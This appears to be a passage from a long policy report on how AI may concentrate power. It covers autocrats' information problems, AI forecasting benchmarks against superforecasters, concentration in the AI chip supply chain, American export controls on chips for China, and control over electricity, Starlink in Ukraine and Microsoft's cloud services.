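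The economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1960s that a computer could solve the planner's equations in less than a second, but this didn't address how the planner would collect the facts. AI helps more with that, because payments, phones and sensors now record a lot that only local people used to know, and language models can read reports that no statistical office could have processed. Large retailers already forecast demand and move stock centrally on a far larger scale than planners in the 1940s would have expected.

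Yet those retailers work inside a market, and they forecast demand from the purchases of customers who were free to buy something else, at prices that reflected what other people would pay. A state that replaced those choices with its own allocations would gradually lose the data its model had learned from. It would also have no records of products that nobody had yet tried to sell. AI therefore seems more likely to help a government direct parts of a market economy, such as tax, credit or transport, than to help it replace the market. That could still weaken a traditional check on central power, since a ruler who can direct more of an economy without ruining it has less need to leave decisions to others.

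Fear also keeps rulers from knowing who is loyal, because the more power a ruler has over people, the more reason they have to hide their dislike. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the *dictator's dilemma* in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). Officials hide bad news for the same reason. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported enormous harvests that did not exist, and the state took grain based on those figures. This contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

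AI could ease this problem by giving the ruler information that does not pass through frightened officials. Software that estimates harvests from satellite images would have exposed the false reports. AI might also detect discontent from people's private messages or purchases.

The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that machine learning can mislead autocrats. Machine learning needs feedback to correct its mistakes. Democracies get some from elections, a free press and open criticism, but autocracies suppress these. Their models learn from what people dare to say and from the categories officials already use, so they can repeat the ruler's own assumptions while appearing objective. A ruler who trusts them may become both more confident and more mistaken.

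Collecting more data does not reveal opposition that people hide. Suppose that 40 per cent of people oppose the ruler but three-quarters of them hide it, so that only 10 per cent appear hostile. A random sample of a thousand people would show about 10 per cent opposed, give or take two points. A sample of a million would shrink that margin to almost nothing but still miss the 30 per cent who hide their opposition. If the government then punishes the people it has identified and nine-tenths of its opponents learn to hide, measured opposition falls to 4 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind.

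Whether AI eases the dilemma therefore depends on what the ruler wants to know. Fear doesn't change how a farmer's wheat field looks in satellite images, but it does change what people post on social media. Purchases and movements fall in between, because people can disguise them only with some difficulty. The Chinese evidence is similarly ambiguous, because fewer protests need not mean fewer grievances. Beraja and colleagues mention an argument that news of local unrest helps China's central government learn what local officials conceal. If so, police who prevent protests also deprive the central government of information.

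### How well machines forecast events

Forecasts of elections, wars and economic policy are easier to evaluate than guesses about loyalty, because the outcome eventually becomes public. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and what happened:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *N* is the number of questions, *q<sub>i</sub>* is the probability the forecaster gave to event *i*, and *o<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

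ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices. The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people bet on or estimate the chances of events. The institute's earlier post *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had put the best AI 0.017 Brier points behind the superforecasters and projected parity for November 2026.

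In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, which combines several models that search for current information and break each question into smaller ones, became the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Failing to find a difference does not prove that none exists, and the institute described the result as parity rather than victory.

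Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single round in July 2024. The people in that round worked mostly alone and updated their forecasts little, although research has found that teams forecast better. The AI systems answered later questions, so the institute had to adjust for differences in difficulty, and it concedes that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

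Good Judgment also asked whether the systems were forecasting at all, since ForecastBench shows its participants the market price. Forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 resolved forecasts, found that 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no better than copying the price in the prompt. Without the price, ForecastBench's own baseline models did little better than always answering 50 per cent, though they lack the research tools of the best entries.

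A stricter test compared 527 entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price entrants had seen. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. The two that came closest to beating it were Cassi's system, whose error was 0.022 Brier points below the market's, and the superforecasters, at 0.017 below. The superforecasters had also seen market prices, and their score rests on 57 market questions. Copying market prices therefore explains much of the leaderboard, but these results do not show that the best humans remain ahead of the best machine.

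*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) avoids the old human baseline by reporting a live contest between ten professional forecasters from the site Metaculus and a team of the ten best bots, all answering the same questions. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 but by only 0.26 in summer 2026, a lead that chance could easily explain. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The ForecastBench comparison is weak by itself, but together the two results make it hard to dispute that AI nearly matches skilled human forecasters on ordinary questions.

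Governments could already hire superforecasters, so AI that only matched their accuracy would add little. The larger gain is in speed and volume. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, argued in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he reports changing his mind, partly because a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. A foreign ministry could have new forecasts every morning for every province of every country it follows, which no team of people could provide.

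De Neufville also notes that a single probability is hard to act on. A minister who hears that a neighbouring country has a 30 per cent chance of invading needs to know what would lower that to 10 per cent. This requires *conditional* forecasts of what will happen if the government does one thing rather than another. AI has been worse at these, and in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), experts at the Forecasting Research Institute judge that AI still trails the best superforecasters on them.

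Conditional forecasts are also difficult to check. If countries that receive sanctions later go to war more often, the sanctions may have provoked the wars, or governments may have imposed them because war was already likely. Nobody can rerun history without the sanctions to find out which. The institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on the strategy game *Freeciv*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. Until such tests succeed, governments have more reason to trust AI's predictions of events than its advice on how to act.

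### When rivals lack the forecast

In a contest, a forecast is worth more to someone whose rivals do not have it. Suppose a contract on a prediction market pays $1 if an event happens and costs 60 cents. If only one trader knows the true chance is 75 per cent, that trader expects to gain 15 cents on each contract. Once others learn this, they bid the price up to 75 cents and the expected gain disappears. The founder of one forecasting company told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. He did not expect to repeat it, because the AI had already taken the easy money and people with similar systems were competing for the rest.

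Better forecasts can also give one government an advantage over another. In 1972 Soviet officials knew how badly their harvest had failed, but American officials did not. The Soviet Union quietly bought about a quarter of the American wheat crop at subsidised prices before the market reacted. The United States later used satellites to estimate foreign harvests, which made another such surprise less likely.

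Some forecasts keep their value when people share them. A flood warning protects one town just as well if the next town has it too. The forecasts that could concentrate power are those that help one side outbid, outmanoeuvre or surprise another. If anyone can buy a good forecast for $8, accuracy based on public information gives no government much of an edge. To gain one, a government would need private information, such as intercepted messages, or the ability to act on a forecast before others can.

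### What more computing cannot remove

Even a perfect forecaster cannot always be right. If an event has a true probability *p* and someone forecasts *q*, the expected Brier score is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(q-o)^2\right] = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Better analysis can reduce the first term to zero, but not the second. For an event with a 70 per cent chance, the best possible expected score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Alexander quotes, think that this irreducible error is large in geopolitics and that trained humans are already close to the limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans on questions like elections. Parity between the two is consistent with their prediction, but also with AI being about to overtake human forecasters. Alexander expects the next year or two to show whether they are right.

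The share of the error that is irreducible depends on what the forecaster can observe. In a *chaotic* system, such as the weather, tiny differences in the starting conditions grow until they dominate the outcome. If small errors double every two days, measuring the starting conditions twice as accurately extends a useful forecast by only two days, and measuring them a thousand times as accurately extends it by about 20. A faster computer can improve the model, but it cannot supply missing measurements. Politics may sometimes be just as sensitive to small differences, such as when a revolt depends on whether one officer obeys an order.

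Opponents limit prediction in a different way, because they can react to it. Suppose a smuggler uses the northern of two roads 70 per cent of the time. A border patrol that learns this can wait there and catch 70 per cent of the trips, until the smuggler notices and changes roads. If the smuggler then chooses by tossing a coin, no amount of computing will let the patrol guess right more than half the time, and the government needs a second patrol to cover the other road. Real opponents are rarely disciplined enough to choose at random, and AI may be very good at finding the habits they fail to hide.

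## Who controls chips and computing capacity

Some governments and firms can keep others from getting the equipment that produces forecasts, though few can keep a good forecast to themselves for long. Training and running AI models requires *compute*, or specialised computing capacity. Its supply depends on several *chokepoints*, which are inputs that many need, few control and nobody can quickly replace.

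### From gallium to chatbots

The supply chain for AI chips begins with refined minerals such as gallium and rare earths. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines for the most advanced form of *lithography*, which uses extreme-ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits onto silicon. TSMC uses these machines to manufacture processors that Nvidia, Google and others design. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make *high-bandwidth memory*, which has to sit beside the processor, and *advanced packaging* joins the memory and processor into a working AI chip. Cloud companies install the chips in data centres and rent them to the developers of AI models.

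Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated each step is, using the HHI, on which anything above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated.

| Step | Largest share | Counted by | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium production | China, 99% | Country | 9,804 |
| Rare-earth processing | China, 90% | Country | 8,100 |
| Leading-edge lithography | ASML, 100% | Firm | 10,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Top firm, 57% | Firm | 4,174 |
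| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | Firm | 8,100 |
| Cloud services | Top three firms, 63% | Firm | 1,410 |
| Use of models | Top firm, 19% | Firm | about 1,150 |

For AI chips themselves, Akimitsu gives only the leading firm's share of about 86 per cent, which alone would put the index near 7,400.

These figures are minimums because Akimitsu does not square the shares of small suppliers that a source groups together. For example, TSMC's 90 per cent share of advanced packaging gives an index of 90² = 8,100, but if a single firm held the other 10 per cent, the index would be 8,200. Akimitsu also grades each figure for quality, from official statistics down to proxies for quantities nobody has measured.

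Akimitsu concludes that the debate about monopoly in AI focuses on model developers, who are the least concentrated part of the supply chain, and that merger law can't reach the most concentrated parts. No American agency can break up China's refining industry or create a second ASML. Governments therefore fight over these parts with export controls and subsidies.

The figures for models and cloud services are the weakest. The model figure comes from a single day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to the model they choose. It leaves out the many people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly, so the true index is probably higher. The cloud figure measures revenue from all cloud services, because nobody publishes the equivalent for AI chips.

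Part of the contrast between minerals and models also arises because minerals are counted by country and models by firm. Counting by country treats all of China's refineries as one supplier. When Akimitsu counted the developers of leading models by country too, the index was about 5,500 in 2026 (from only 23 models), slightly above the 5,054 for rare-earth mining. The positions of ASML and TSMC don't depend on whether firms or countries are counted, so the evidence for extreme concentration is strongest in the middle of the chain.

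### Why losing an input matters more than its price

A supplier with a monopoly can raise its price or stop selling. Akimitsu argues that, for the minerals in AI hardware, only the loss of supply is a serious threat. The argument rests on a standard result about costs:

$$\frac{\partial \ln C}{\partial \ln p_i} = \theta_i$$

Here *C* is the cost of making a product, *p<sub>i</sub>* is the price of one input, and *θ<sub>i</sub>* is that input's share of the cost. A 1 per cent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by *θ<sub>i</sub>* per cent. Suppose a $30,000 piece of data-centre equipment contains $3 worth of gallium. If the price of gallium rises tenfold, the equipment costs $27 more, an increase of less than 0.1 per cent. But without gallium, the manufacturer can't make the equipment at all.

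Gallium goes mainly into power electronics, radio components and lasers, while AI processors are made from silicon. A shortage would therefore affect data centres mostly through their power supplies and optical links, where designers have some alternatives. Losing access to ASML's machines or TSMC's packaging would be much harder to work around.

Cutting off a rival's access to an input also takes time to have an effect. The rival cannot get new chips, but its installed ones keep running, so the cutoff limits its growth more than its present strength.

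### Cutting others off and watching them

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) distinguishes two ways a state can use a position at the centre of a network. The *chokepoint effect* is the ability to cut others off. The *panopticon effect*, named after a prison design that lets one guard see into every cell, is the ability to watch what flows through. Both are possible because networks tend to grow *hubs*, members with far more connections than the rest. A state can use a hub only if it has legal authority over the hub and its own laws and agencies let it give the relevant orders.

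SWIFT, the Belgian service that banks use to send one another payment instructions, shows both effects. The United States obtained payment records from SWIFT after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2012 European law forced SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. The United States needed Europe's agreement to disconnect them because SWIFT is subject to European law. On the internet, Farrell and Newman found only the panopticon effect. The United States could make American companies hand over data without asking any ally, but it had no domestic institutions that could order them to cut off another country.

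Control over chips is more like control over SWIFT, the interbank messaging network. The United States has long had an export-licensing system, and it claims authority even over chips that foreign factories make with American technology. It has no direct authority over ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, but the Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China under American pressure.

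Chips are harder to monitor than payments because the seller's government doesn't automatically learn who uses a chip after the sale, but it can require the buyer to find out. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes such a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports. Chinese importers have to vet their customers, including those who use the chips remotely, to keep out anyone on American blacklists.

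### Owners, users and governments

The research group Epoch AI estimates that five *hyperscalers*, companies with very large fleets of data centres, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone owned about a quarter of the total, equivalent to around 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were introduced in 2022. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent.

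Epoch AI made these estimates by combining sales figures, company accounts and its own studies of large data centres. It then converted every chip to an equivalent number of H100s, based on the chip's top speed at one kind of arithmetic. This conversion ignores differences in memory and software. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI thinks smuggling may be significant but probably falls well short of the millions of chips China would need to close much of the gap.

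Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, rather than how much they owned.

| Developer | Compute used (thousand H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | Its parent company |
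| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | Rented from Google and Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 | Its parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551–700 | Its parent company |

OpenAI may have used more compute than any other developer, but it owned very little of it. The estimated ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have used more, partly because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips between its own developers, its other products and its cloud customers. Some developers also depend on competitors for compute. Anthropic rents it from Google, and both now rent it from SpaceX, which also makes AI models.

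A government can have legal authority over chips that it neither owns nor uses. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) mentions a New York Times report about a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. YTL owned the building, and Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips there for the Chinese company Alibaba. Speedmatrix could have stopped the service, and Malaysia's government could have closed the building. American officials could not have done either directly, but they could refuse to license more chips. A list of the chips' owners and locations would not have shown that Alibaba used them or that American law applied.

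### American controls on chips for China

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022, and has since both tightened and loosened the controls. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that in January 2026 officials stopped presuming they would refuse applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, and began considering them case by case. Exporters had to show, among other things, that the United States had enough of the chips for itself.

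In May, BIS confirmed that licence requirements for advanced chips depended on where a company was headquartered, so a Chinese firm's foreign subsidiary needed a licence just as its parent did (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). But Chinese firms could also rent chips owned by others. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026), a Russian report that cites the South China Morning Post, puts the foreign compute available to China this way at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. By Epoch AI's estimates, the 2026 figure is about as much compute as Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

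A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, and data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their holder later starts using them to serve Chinese customers above the threshold. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports, so America's leverage over those chips depends mainly on their owners wanting to buy more.

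The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. The hyperscalers could gain a larger share of compute in those countries because they can import chips more easily than local competitors.

Few people had to agree to the change. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The rule took effect on the day it was published, and the public then had 60 days to comment. Congress and the courts could still overturn it, but data centres around the world had to comply with it in the meantime.

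It is too early to measure the effect on Chinese developers. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more in the worst case, if it lost all its overseas compute. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had already missed its planned release date in November, partly because American companies had become better at preventing *distillation*, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. Delays at Chinese companies over the next year will therefore be hard to attribute to chips alone.

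Companies may also be getting around the controls. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with banned Nvidia chips and using others in Thailand, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The title presents the allegation as fact, and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. If it is true, Kimi K3, one of China's leading models, was built partly with chips that American law was meant to keep out of reach.

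### What Huawei and Google can replace

China's main alternative to Nvidia is Huawei. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the computing capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They used the type, size and number of cooling units to calculate how much heat the buildings could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. Four buildings could support 286 megawatts. They then assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months before the building opened.

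The three buildings already running have an estimated capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents (90 per cent confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000), about 7 per cent of the compute at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Even the top of the interval is about an eighth of Colossus 2. The images show cooling equipment but not chips, so the estimate would be too high if Huawei had left many racks empty. China could also spread its chips over more sites, but Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

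Huawei's output suggests that the gap extends beyond one site. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 6 million or so. Huawei's flagship chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300, so its 2026 output would provide roughly 25 times less compute in total. They expect Huawei to stay around four years behind until 2030. Huawei is behind mainly because its manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines and so can't fit as many transistors onto a chip as TSMC can. Huawei is trying to compensate with bigger chips and by linking thousands of them together.

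Google has been much more successful at replacing Nvidia. Epoch AI attributes Google's lead in compute to TPUs, the processors Google designs itself. At the end of 2025 these were equivalent to almost 4 million H100s, or about a fifth of the world's AI compute. Nvidia's position is therefore easier to challenge than its market share suggests, at least for a company with Google's money and engineers. But TSMC manufactures Google's chips too, so Google still depends on the chokepoints further up the supply chain, whereas Huawei has had to find substitutes for nearly all the chokepoints at once.

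### Whether use wears a chokepoint out

Farrell and Newman say that states may overuse these tools and that their targets may respond. One response is to build a substitute as insurance against being cut off. Suppose a country would lose $100 billion if a supplier cut it off, and making its own substitute would cost $20 billion more than buying. The substitute is worth building once the chance of being cut off exceeds 20 per cent. When a supplier cuts off one customer, every other customer sees a greater chance of being cut off too.

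There is some evidence that restricting chip exports pushes buyers towards domestic suppliers. Epoch AI reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of AI compute after stricter American controls interrupted Nvidia's official exports. But China had been subsidising its own chip industry since well before 2022, so the controls probably sped up an existing policy. Huawei's chips are also much worse than Nvidia's, and China still has far less compute than the American hyperscalers.

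By contrast, China's restrictions on gallium, a chokepoint it controls, had by 2025 led to plans for more production elsewhere but no visible fall in concentration. China began requiring export licences in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. Companies in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan, South Korea and the United States have since announced projects to produce more gallium. But Akimitsu's index for gallium rose from 9,401 in 2020 to 9,804 in 2025, as the last significant production outside China stopped.

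Gallium should be one of the easier inputs to replace. Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina, and producers can extract gallium at existing refineries by adding equipment. But Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese gallium appeared, and a new producer risks having to do the same unless a government guarantees its sales. Advanced lithography machines are harder to replace, and Somala and Bye think China probably won't succeed in making its own until after 2030.

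A government that uses a chokepoint to hold a rival back can gain several years, even if it eventually loses the market. A government that wants to influence a rival's behaviour loses more by cutting off supplies, because the threat of a cutoff works only while the rival still needs the supplies and still receives them. Licensing some sales, as the United States did with the H200, preserves that threat and helps officials learn who is using the chips, but it also gives the rival more compute.

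Other customers may also start looking for alternatives, but they have few in AI chips. Huawei can barely supply China. In November 2026, according to a headline in The Business Times, Asian data centres facing the loss of Chinese business were looking for American clients.

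## Electricity, satellites and cloud services as means of control

A country that loses access to new chips can keep running the ones it has, but the owner of a power line, a satellite network or a cloud service can affect its customers' operations within hours.

Such an owner can refuse service, degrade it, decide who gets it first, observe how customers use it, or set conditions on its use. How much each matters depends on how soon the customer notices, how long it needs to find a substitute and how long its reserves last. A hospital with three days of diesel can survive a two-day power cut, but a threat to disconnect it for a month is far more serious because nobody could build it a new power line in that time. The times below are rough estimates.

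| Power | Example | When the customer notices | Time needed to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | A cloud company closes an account | At once | Minutes with a tested backup, otherwise weeks or months |
| Degrade | A satellite network drops its links to fast-moving drones | Hours or days, because it looks like a fault | Days to change tactics, months or years to change networks |
| Give priority | A utility connects one data centre before another | On learning its connection date | Months to appeal, years to build another supply |
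| Observe | A cloud company examines a customer's usage records | Possibly never | Days or weeks to encrypt or move data, once the customer knows |
| Set conditions | A contract forbids military use | On reading the contract, or when the owner enforces it | The notice period, if there is one |

### Electricity

The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's total, and expected them to use about 945 by 2030. One site drawing a constant gigawatt would use 8.76 terawatt-hours a year, about 2 per cent of what all data centres used in 2024. Their share of electricity use can be much higher locally. In Ireland, it was 22 per cent of metered electricity in 2024, according to the national statistics office.

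The agency estimates that a data centre takes two to three years to build, but a new transmission line in an advanced economy takes four to eight. Dominion Energy, which supplies the world's largest cluster of data centres, in northern Virginia, said in 2024 that the biggest new sites might wait up to seven years for a connection. New power stations also have to wait. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical American project completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from connection request to operation, compared with less than two in 2008.

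Some companies avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own electricity, usually by burning gas in turbines beside the data centre. A 300-megawatt site with no grid connection needs six 50-megawatt turbines, and its operator might install eight in case some fail. The operator also needs a gas pipeline and a pollution permit, and three manufacturers make most of the large turbines. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, ran turbines in Memphis for about a year before the county health department granted a permit for 15 of them in July 2025. The company had argued that temporary turbines did not need a permit. On-site generation makes a company less dependent on the utility but more dependent on gas suppliers, turbine makers and regulators.

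*Artificial Power* (2025), by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that large AI firms are both powerful and exposed. It says that the largest technology firms benefit from building data centres even if AI disappoints, and that they are redirecting energy infrastructure towards their own needs. It also calls their power contingent, partly because AI cost so much and earned so little. The point about earnings is now out of date. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), by Benjamin Todd, puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026.

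Scarce electricity gives the largest firms an advantage over smaller ones. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island for 20 years so that its owner could afford to restart it. Few start-ups could commit to buying so much power for so long.

The same firms are in a weaker position against governments. A 2025 Texas law requires new sites that use 75 megawatts or more to let the grid operator cut their supply in an emergency. Local voters have the most influence before construction. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre linked to Amazon, though the developer then pursued the project outside the city. A company can choose another town before it builds, but once it has installed billions of dollars' worth of equipment, it can't easily leave if the utility or the state changes the terms.

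Electricity therefore widens the gap between large and small AI firms while making the large ones depend more on the state. Electricity gives these large firms little direct control over the public because they mostly buy it rather than supply it, so they may raise a town's bills but can't cut off its power.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Communications are different, because a technology company may own the network that an army uses. Since 2022, Ukraine has relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. In September 2022 Ukraine asked for coverage as far as Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, so that sea drones could attack the Russian fleet. Musk refused, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. A Ukrainian presidential adviser said the refusal had allowed the fleet to keep firing missiles at cities. In July 2025 Reuters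 reported that Musk had also ordered a shutdown of coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a counter-offensive in September 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

A larger dispute began in October 2026 over Starshield, the military version of Starlink, which Ukraine uses to control drones. Service deteriorated without warning and disrupted a number of missions, according to *Ukraine says SpaceX restricted Starlink services, disrupting military operations* (Butenko, Yeung and colleagues, 2026). The Trump administration had just threatened to stop sharing intelligence unless Ukraine halted its strikes on Russian energy facilities. Musk had written that President Volodymyr Zelensky had "gone too far" with strikes on fuel facilities. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky, said the timing could not be a coincidence.

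Ukraine's defence ministry said that SpaceX was imposing a speed limit of 161 kilometres per hour, as reported in Meduza's *‘Starshield systems are owned and controlled by the U.S. government.’* (2026). Zelensky said that interceptor drones must fly faster than this to catch Russia's Shahed attack drones, but lose contact with their operators when they do, according to ABC News' *Zelenskyy warns Starshield restrictions threaten Ukraine’s energy defenses* (2026). The limit therefore disabled one important use of the network while leaving others, such as sending messages from a trench, largely unaffected.

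The parties disagree about who ordered the Starlink restrictions. Musk said on 14 October that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, and that the military and "ultimately POTUS" (the president) decided any limits. Trump denied making the decision but said Musk was not to blame. ABC News' *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance hinted the White House had coordinated with Musk, while the secretaries of state and defence denied that the administration was involved. Unnamed sources in CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* said Musk decided to impose the restrictions.

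Musk accepted responsibility for restricting the civilian service. He said Ukraine had broken Starlink's terms by using it for offensive drone strikes, and that SpaceX had closed the "loophole". Beskrestnov replied that civilian terminals on drones already stopped working above 70–90 kilometres per hour in Ukraine and did not work at all in Russia, so the army could not have used them for medium-range or deep strikes. Both statements appear in ABC News' *Ukraine disputes Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms of service* (2026).

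On 24 October Ukraine's defence minister announced that full service had returned, with stable connections above 400 kilometres per hour. But by mid-November Zelensky again reported the 161-kilometre-per-hour limit along the front and over occupied territory. In an interview published on 26 November, he said that service was normal in Ukrainian-held territory but still restricted in occupied areas, according to Charter 97's Russian-language report *SpaceX частично сняла ограничения Starlink для Украины* (2026). The remaining restrictions matter for air defence because interceptors have less time to catch a drone if they can't chase it from the moment it crosses the front.

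Ukraine did not know whom to bargain with over the Starshield restrictions. "We are asking one side, they say it's the other," Zelensky told the BBC (Goncharova, 2026, *Starshield restrictions still hampering Ukraine's drone defenses, Zelensky tells BBC*). If Musk acted alone, a private citizen limited an army's operations. If the White House gave the order, it used a company to put pressure on another government while denying that it had done so. The public evidence doesn't show which of these happened or allow a good estimate of the damage. Zelensky said Ukraine was intercepting about 70 per cent of Russia's fastest drones, but gave no figure for how many it would have stopped without the restrictions.

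Switching to another network would take far longer than the roughly ten days the first restrictions lasted. In April 2025 the European satellite operator Eutelsat had fewer than a thousand terminals in Ukraine, compared with about 50,000 for Starlink. The European Commission could do little more than call on SpaceX to restore full service, a call reported in The Ukrainian Tribune's *SpaceX must urgently restore full services for Ukraine* (2026).

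### Two disputes over Microsoft's services

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never ceased or suspended its services to the court. A Microsoft spokesperson said the company had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official.

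These reports can all be true if Khan lost one email account while the court kept the rest. They don't establish whether Microsoft or the court disconnected it. Either way, American sanctions affected a prosecutor in The Hague through an American supplier. Khan could open a new email account in minutes, but an institution needs much longer to replace software its whole staff uses. In October 2025 the court confirmed that it planned to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a European alternative.

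In the other dispute, Microsoft acted against a military customer without any known order from the US government. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had used Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of a huge number of phone calls by Palestinians. The Israeli military said Microsoft was not working with it on storing or processing data. Microsoft reviewed the claims and found evidence for parts of the report. On 25 September it announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, and said its terms did not allow mass surveillance of civilians.

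Microsoft also said that it had examined its own business records and not the customer's content. A cloud owner may therefore be able to cut off a use that it doesn't know about, and in this case Microsoft learned of the use from journalists. Losing Microsoft was probably only an inconvenience for the customer, which had seven weeks' warning and another supplier willing to take the data. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data within days of the August article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud, and an Israeli official said Microsoft's decision had not damaged the military's capabilities.

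### What SpaceX gains by owning so much

SpaceX combines several kinds of infrastructure that usually have separate owners. Its rockets made about half of the world's orbital launches in 2024, and it runs the largest satellite network. In February 2026 it acquired xAI, along with the Colossus data centres and the social network X. It has since bought the coding tool Cursor and renamed it Grok Build, according to DevOps.com's *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build* (2026).

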